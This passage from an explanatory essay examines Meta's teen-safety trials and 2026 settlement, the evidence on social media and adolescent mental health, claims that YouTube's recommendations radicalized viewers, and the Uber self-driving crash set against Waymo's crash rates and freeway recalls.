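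Lawyers for teenagers and states built their cases around things that Meta had made, said or done. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) described the Oakland trial as a test of whether the company can be held accountable for its features rather than its content. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about. False assurances about safety are Meta's own statements, so a deception claim does not treat Meta as the publisher of someone else's. The states also sued under COPPA, a children's privacy law, over data that Meta collected from users under 13.

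The line between design and publishing is hard to draw. In a 2023 ruling on personal-injury claims, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, considered each disputed feature separately. She let plaintiffs sue over weak age checks and parental controls. But she held that Section 230 protected the platforms from claims that they were defective because they had endless feeds or lacked default time limits and nighttime blocks. She reasoned that fixing these alleged defects would change how and when a platform publishes users' posts.

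In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial. She found real factual disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

### Two verdicts and a court order

The first big test was the case of a young woman known as Kaley. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users about the risks. The jury awarded $6 million in total. Both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*. The sum is trivial for companies of that size, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending.

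New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after investigators created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl and said it soon received sexual content and solicitations. Earlier in 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On August 6 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce that harm (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). Of that, $420 million is for treatment, and most of the rest is for screening and prevention.

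The two sums total $942 million. The jury's penalty punishes Meta for breaking the law, and the judge's fund pays to repair the harm. Meta has said it will appeal. Biedscheid ordered better age checks but declined to make Meta change its algorithms, because of Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech, according to The Piñon Post, a local outlet (*NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026).

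### The August settlement

On August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. New Mexico did not join, so its judgments are not part of the settlement.

The headline figure includes money that Meta may never have to pay. Participating governments will receive about $12.7 billion in installments over ten years whatever happens. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok (Meta, 2026). They would each have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay a matching amount. Half of the conditional money is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's. Some of the rules would also become stricter.

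| Term for users under 18 | As agreed | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours, with Facebook and Instagram counted together | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |

The time limit and the night block are defaults that only a parent can lift, and neither covers direct messages. Meta must also hide like counts, which it had tested in Project Daisy, and mute most notifications during school hours. Teenagers can ask for a feed that recommendation systems do not personalize, but it is not the default. In Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, criticized this arrangement because few users change their defaults. Meta's employees had reached much the same view of optional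 tools.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. It will have access to staff, systems and records, except those protected by attorney-client privilege, and will report to a committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. The exception could be important, given how Meta had used privilege before. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal in the federal case on the day Meta announced it, after raising concerns about that issue (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The agreement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts open. It is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how well Meta is complying.

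The guaranteed sum is large, but Meta can afford it. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.6 percent a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Education Week (2026) gives as $201 billion. The restrictions may cost Meta more if they reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps. They also have drawbacks for users. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that better age checks would mean collecting more data on everyone. Other critics argue that the states used the agreement to obtain some changes that a court could not constitutionally have ordered.

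Meta's announcement argued that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," which is a version of the race that Harris and Raskin blame for the harms of social media. The argument is plausible, and it would explain why a company might hesitate to act alone. It is also convenient for a company that wants its rivals to bear the same restrictions. But Meta accepted a two-hour limit once the legal pressure had changed, before YouTube or TikTok had agreed to anything, so competition had not made a limit impossible.

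### Does social media make teenagers ill?

Haidt makes the case for harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression among American teenagers more than doubled during the 2010s, and self-harm rose especially fast among young girls. He places the change between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved much of their social life onto smartphones, and points to similar trends in other countries. He argues that phones took time away from sleep and friends, that apps such as Instagram exposed girls to constant comparison, and that no other proposed cause fits the timing as well.

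Odgers rejected that conclusion in a review of the book for Nature. Many researchers have looked for large effects, she wrote, and have found small or mixed ones. When heavy use and depression occur together, the depression may have come first, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. She also listed other possible causes of distress in the United States, including economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic. Trends over time cannot show whether phones caused the distress, since much else changed in the 2010s.

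The best-known correlational study is *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019). They analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The association was slightly more negative than the one between well-being and regularly eating potatoes.

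Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this figure combines boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain roughly 2 to 4 percent of the variation. That is still modest, but much larger than the association with eating potatoes. Neither figure establishes causation.

Orben does not regard social media as harmless, either. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), she and her colleagues followed British people aged 10 to 21. Higher use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged about 11 to 13, boys aged about 14 to 15, and both sexes at about 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted higher use a year later, as Odgers would expect.

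Experiments can test whether social media lowers well-being or unhappy people use it more, because researchers choose at random who gives up the app. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the exact middle of the range past about 4 percent of other people.

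A larger team led by Allcott repeated the experiment before the 2020 election, with Meta's cooperation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only one. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect. That fits Haidt's view, but researchers who split a sample in many ways will find some patterns by chance.

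These experiments probably miss some of what worries Haidt. The participants were adults, and each left while their friends stayed. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her classmates, but if they all quit together, they may start meeting in the park. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) came closer to measuring the effect on a whole group. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006, so the paper could compare students at colleges that had it with those at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But those students were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits, and early Facebook had little in common with Instagram today.

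In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. It described possible harms, such as lost sleep and unhealthy comparison, and possible benefits, such as support from friends. Scientific American also mentions evidence that moderate users do better than young people who use no social media. The committee still recommended industry standards for design and better ways to report online abuse, so it did not think precautions had to wait for proof.

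Industry money makes this evidence harder to interpret. O'Connor and her collaborators found that at least half of the high-profile social media research they examined had ties to technology companies that the researchers should have disclosed, and that many had not disclosed them. This is a reason to read reassuring studies with care, but it does not make them wrong. The 2025 experiment found some harm even though Meta helped run it.

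A small average effect can also include serious harm to a few teenagers. If Instagram lowered the well-being of 5 percent of teenagers by one standard deviation, which is a large drop, and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is about the size of the effect the deactivation experiments found. Nobody has shown that the harm is distributed like this, but the example shows how Kaley's jury could be right about her even if Odgers is right about teenagers in general.

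Judge Biedscheid went further than the National Academies when he found that Meta's platforms had contributed to depression and suicide risk among young people in New Mexico. A civil court only has to find a claim more likely true than not, and it relies on experts who draw on the same disputed research. His ruling matters greatly for Meta but adds no new data to the scientific debate.

### The four questions

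Meta's researchers warned the company about Instagram's effect on teenagers' body image by 2019, and Béjar warned its leaders about unwanted sexual advances in 2021. Haugen's disclosures made much of this public the same year. Unlike the warnings about Myanmar, these came from people the company paid to find problems. The warnings did not prove widespread mental illness, but precautions are by definition taken before harm is proven.

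Meta could have set time limits, muted notifications and checked ages more strictly years before it did. These features were fairly easy to build. The main drawback was lower engagement, and therefore less advertising revenue, though teenagers would also have lost some privacy and freedom. As Project Daisy showed, each measure's benefits were uncertain. More research would have cost Meta very little by comparison, though it might have produced findings the company didn't want.

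Meta studied teenagers, tested hiding likes and built dozens of safety tools, and in 2024 it made stronger protections automatic. But it left many tools optional after employees had noticed that few people used them, and it accepted strict default limits only once a trial was under way. Plaintiffs also allege that it buried unfavorable research, which Meta denies.

The evidence that Instagram has harmed teenagers on average is weak. Experiments suggest small effects, mostly in adults, and the correlations have several possible explanations. There is better evidence that some teenagers were harmed, especially by strangers who approached them for sex. The evidence that Meta had warning signs and was slow to act on them is much stronger still, because it comes largely from the company's own files. However, plaintiffs' lawyers selected much of what the public has seen.

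## YouTube's recommendations and the charge of radicalization

By 2018 many journalists and researchers suspected that YouTube was turning ordinary viewers into political extremists. They blamed its recommendation system, which Google had tuned to keep people watching. Employees had also warned executives about the videos the site promoted, but their warnings had no effect. Researchers who looked for mass radicalization, however, have found little evidence of it, at least since YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019.

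### Why critics expected extremism

YouTube sells advertising, and in 2012 it concluded that it could show more ads if people watched for longer. It set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and rewrote its recommendation system to reach that goal. In 2015 it added a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to better predict what each person would watch next. YouTube met the goal in October 2016. This history comes from *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald.

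In a simplified example of ranking by watch time, the system has two videos to offer a woman who has just watched a campaign speech. It predicts a 30 percent chance that she will click on a calm analysis, and that she will watch for four minutes if she does. For an angry rant, it predicts a 20 percent chance and ten minutes. The expected watch time is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes for the analysis and 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes for the rant, so the system ranks the rant higher. The calculation doesn't depend on politics or on whether the rant is true. The system then records what she does and uses it in later predictions.

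Watch time was in some ways a better target than clicks, because people soon leave a video with a misleading title. But it rewarded whatever held attention, and critics thought outrage and conspiracy theories did that best.

Guillaume Chaslot, the best-known of these critics, worked on the recommendation system in 2010 and 2011. He wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks was to increase viewing time, which seemed harmless to him then. The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) describes a program he later wrote that started from a search result and followed the "up next" recommendations from video to video, using no viewing history.

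The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew on Chaslot's work in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (The New York Times, 2018). She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes change, then says it is only giving them what they want (CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization*). She also admitted that good data was hard to find because Google shared little with outsiders.

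The theory is plausible, but it depends on how viewers behave. Many people close a rant after ten seconds, and a system that maximizes watch time should learn to stop offering them rants. Chaslot's program could show where a chain of recommendations led, but not how many people followed it. He had also stopped working on the system before YouTube set its 2012 goal, so he was studying the later version from outside.

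### What employees proposed

Some YouTube employees were worried, though Tristan Harris may be right that nobody there foresaw the results. Bloomberg spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees, who described a series of warnings and rejected proposals.

The clearest case is a proposal by Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google. Before he left in 2016, he suggested a third category, between allowed and removed, for videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules. They would stay on the site, but YouTube would stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down. Moderators had already used this approach in YouTube's early years for some videos praising anorexia.

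In February 2018 a video calling victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, and management refused. Around the same time, an employee grouped videos linked to the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, and found that they ranked alongside music, sports and gaming in engagement. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall the executives seeing this experiment. A former executive said that lawyers had told employees outside moderation not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken YouTube's legal position.

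YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. It said it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016 and had used satisfaction surveys since 2017, though it would not explain either in detail. Google sometimes put concerns about content ahead of engagement. In October 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a YouTube plan to pay video makers according to engagement. Two people familiar with the discussion said he feared it would trap viewers further in their existing beliefs, but a third said the plan was too complicated.

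Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and YouTube disputed their overall account. But Zunger spoke under his own name, and YouTube later did roughly what he had asked.

### The 2019 change

YouTube announced the change on January 25, 2019, a day after BuzzFeed published a critical investigation (Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*). It would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. People would rate videos, and software would learn from the ratings to find similar ones. The change applied to less than 1 percent of videos and began in the United States. The affected videos stayed on the site and could still appear in searches and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

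That June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* claimed that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent. The version on Google's India blog says instead that the number of views fell by that much. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the average drop in watch time at 70 percent, comparing four weeks in September and October with January.

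The 70 percent figure covers only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube also chose which videos counted as borderline and did not publish the viewing hours behind the percentage. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) noted in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that nobody had independently checked YouTube's claims against data on what people watched. The change may well have worked, but the evidence for how much it worked comes only from YouTube.

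### Do viewers move toward extremes?

One way to look for radicalization is to follow the same people over several years. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) did this using more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. It compared alt-right channels with two milder groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, and the "alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies embracing them.

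The researchers found that, of the people they could track who had commented only on the milder channels in 2017, about 12 percent went on to comment on alt-right videos. The figure was roughly 5 percent for people who had commented only on large media channels. About 40 percent of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels.

This is the best evidence for a path toward extremism, but it doesn't show what led people along it. A commenter might have followed a recommendation or seen a favorite podcaster interview somebody from the alt-right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who made five random moves through YouTube's recommendations. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the user reached an alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05 percent of the time by following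 recommended videos.

Browsing records give a broader picture than comments, because most viewers never comment. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 309,813 Americans. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, although the group that watched mainly these channels for news did not grow. Far-right videos did not become more common late in a sitting or in longer sittings, as they should have if recommendations were pulling viewers to the right. Of far-right views, 36 percent immediately followed another YouTube video, while 41 percent came from other websites.

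These results are evidence against the idea that recommendations radicalize viewers in a single evening. They are less informative about a slow change in taste over months, after which a viewer might go to a far-right channel without a recommendation.

Chen and colleagues had data on both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. They surveyed 1,181 Americans who had installed software that recorded their browsing. Only 6 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for four-fifths of the time participants spent on those channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have expressed hostility toward women or resentment of Black people in an earlier survey.

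Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly. A viewer had to follow a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. This happened to 3 percent of participants and made up 0.01 percent of video visits. For channels classed as extremist rather than "alternative", the figure was 1 percent of participants. Even that could be a lot of people on a site with hundreds of millions of users, as the researchers acknowledged, but it is far from the usual experience.

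### Separating the system from the viewer

If someone watches far-right videos, the recommendations may have caused it, or they may have followed her tastes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two with automated accounts. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then continued with that person's next 60 videos. The other three chose from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first video in the sidebar. The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and subtracted:

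preference = partisanship of the person's own choices − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the system would have supplied. The average across the histories of 125 people, many of whom watched a lot of far-right videos, was positive for all three rules, and the difference was largest for the most extreme viewers. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

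So the system of the early 2020s tended to pull extreme viewers toward the center. But the experiment can't show how those viewers acquired their tastes. If YouTube's old recommendations had drawn someone to the far right in 2017, the subtraction would count that taste as her own preference.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) describes the results of earlier audits as mixed and argues that audits using simulated users without a viewing history probably underestimate radicalization, because those users never trigger the feedback between viewing and recommendations. Other audits have found that recommendations favor mainstream content. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarizes one by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who examined about 800 political channels and found that recommendations favored mainstream and politically neutral ones.

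### Newer studies

People can also watch a slanted video without believing it. In four experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and controlled what it recommended to nearly 9,000 people. Making the recommendations more partisan had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and critics were worried about years of exposure.

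Two papers from 2026 are less reassuring. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible in the recommendations, even though the simulated viewers had no viewing history. This is evidence of bias in the system itself. However, the study concerns politicians in an election rather than white supremacist channels, and it does not show that anyone's views changed.

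*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) did measure views. The researchers asked Americans twice, a year apart, how willing they were to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. The 52 people who had become markedly more extreme watched videos with 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed about the same. But the more extreme group's exposure to anger fell by 31 percent over the year, whereas a rabbit hole should have increased it. The researchers also could not separate the videos YouTube recommended from those people found for themselves.

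### The missing years

Most of the detailed evidence comes from after the change of January 2019.

| Study | When the data come from | What the researchers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments up to 2018; recommendations from May to July 2019 | Why commenters moved; personalized recommendations |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | January 2016 to December 2019 | What YouTube recommended; viewing on phones |
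| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Viewing on phones; earlier effects on the same people |
| Figeac and colleagues | January to April 2022 | Recommendations to people with a viewing history |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | August 2021 to August 2022 | Which videos people reached through recommendations |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, automated accounts | Viewing histories from 2021 and 2022; experiments in early 2023 | How viewers had acquired their tastes |

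Only the comments and the browsing records cover the years that worried Chaslot and Tufekci, and neither includes the recommendations that people saw at the time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a proper test would require recreating the old YouTube, which they believed was impossible. The later studies therefore can't establish whether the earlier system radicalized viewers. The browsing records are the best evidence from that period, and they offer some evidence against the charge.

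YouTube could have made the question much easier to answer. Researchers needed records of what it had recommended to each user before 2019, including the videos people ignored. They also needed a fair comparison, such as one between randomly chosen users who got the new recommendations and others who kept the old ones. A list of the videos YouTube classed as borderline would have let them check the 70 percent drop. The company must have had some of this data to calculate that figure. In December 2019 it said only that it was "exploring options" for letting outside researchers study its systems.

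### The four questions

Zunger had warned YouTube by 2016, and other employees raised concerns over the next two years. Chaslot and Tufekci made their concerns public in 2018. The employees mostly objected to hateful, false or disturbing videos that the site was spreading, while the larger claim that its recommendations were radicalizing great numbers of viewers came mainly from people outside the company.

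YouTube could have stopped recommending borderline videos in 2016. It would have lost some viewing time, and people who made lawful but unpopular videos would have found it harder to reach an audience. The loss of viewing time would probably have been small, since YouTube said in 2019 that borderline content made up a fraction of 1 percent of what Americans watched. That figure is hard to reconcile with the employee's finding that alt-right videos rivaled music and sports, unless the employee used a much broader category.

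YouTube rejected the precaution when Zunger proposed it and adopted it at least two years later, under heavy criticism in the press. In the meantime it hired more moderators, promoted established news sources, and removed thousands of channels or cut off their advertising.

The evidence of mass radicalization is weak. Some people, such as Caleb Cain, have described how YouTube drew them into extremism, and the studies do not rule out such cases. The Los Angeles jury that found YouTube negligent in 2026 was considering a young woman's mental health, not political extremism. The evidence that YouTube turned down an affordable precaution is considerably stronger and does not depend on whether the critics were right about radicalization. In 2016 the company had no independent studies to reassure it, and the reassuring studies available now mostly describe the system after YouTube had changed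 it.

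## Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators could reconstruct the crash almost moment by moment, whereas nobody can recreate the YouTube of 2016. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, was testing similar cars in the same metropolitan area. Its driverless cars now carry passengers and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The two companies were building the same product, so the difference between them must come from something other than the technology.

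### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The fullest account of the collision is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

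| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Driving along the next lane and standing still by turns |
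| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognized an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

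The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and from what that type of object usually does. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes.

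The system also did not account for jaywalkers, though Uber knew to expect them. Its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) or changing the braking very abruptly. During that second, the system checked that the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. The car covered about 60 feet in that time. If the system could still prevent the crash within its braking limits, it would then brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of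 the impact.

Uber feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. That was a sensible worry, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking could be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected that Uber had not provided enough other protection for when the danger was real.

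The Volvo came with some of that protection. Its factory system could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

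### Why the NTSB did not stop at the driver

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

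But the NTSB also found that Uber had made such a lapse likely. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it among air traffic controllers and ships' crews. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver now had more to do, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she picked up her phone. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

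The unit that developed the cars employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Uber required drug tests but seldom carried them out, and nobody tested this operator even after the crash. The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. An organization's safety culture is the habits and authority that determine whether it acts on warnings.

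It also criticized Arizona, which did not require a company with an operator in each car to apply to the state or explain how it would keep that person attentive. California had required permits since 2014, but in December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without one. When California revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Uber got a California permit the following year, but a company that can move its test cars to another state has some choice about who supervises it.

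The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit an assessment of their own safety but didn't require one. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber and Volvo had solved the radar problem, so the factory braking system stayed on. The software kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalkers, and no longer delayed braking. Uber set up a safety department under experienced managers and limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

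In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber had spent several months improving the software by then, so the simulation doesn't show that Uber could have written it in March. But putting a second operator in the car required no new technology, and Uber had stopped doing so less than six months before the crash.

### Waymo's crash rates

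Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2013 Google let employees use prototypes that drove themselves on highways but still needed a person to watch the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had recorded these employees napping, putting on makeup and looking at their phones. Google abandoned that version and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver, although it still used human operators in testing. The same inattention that Uber failed to control led Google to give up a product it might have sold years earlier. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

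By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
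| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counted the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It calculated the human crash rates from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report to the police, but did not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Waymo's researchers described the method in a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

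These results are very good, and the sample is now large enough that luck is unlikely to explain the difference in injuries. But it is too small to tell much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would compare better with Waymo. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

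The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries. In San Francisco, they had only 35 percent fewer crashes overall, and in Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4 percent more.

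The injury figure is reassuringly close to Waymo's own, but both analyses depend on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that it publishes voluntarily. The IIHS researchers could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because those companies do not publish their driverless miles. The researchers warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

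### School buses and closed freeways

Regulators have scrutinized Waymo despite its good average safety record. In December 2025 it issued a recall, in the form of a software update, because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Its recall filing reported no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked (Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's cars were covering more miles by then, so the count does not prove that the problem grew, but the update did not end it.

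Something similar happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It later resumed freeway trips. Its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic.

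On November 11, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing a danger to construction workers. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles but still had no lasting remedy at the end of November. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

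Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and its cars hit nothing. But it kept sending cars onto freeways through eight incidents of a kind it had supposedly dealt with in June, and stopped only when a regulator intervened. Its published crash rates could not have revealed this problem, because they exclude freeways and don't count near misses with workers.

### Cruise and Tesla

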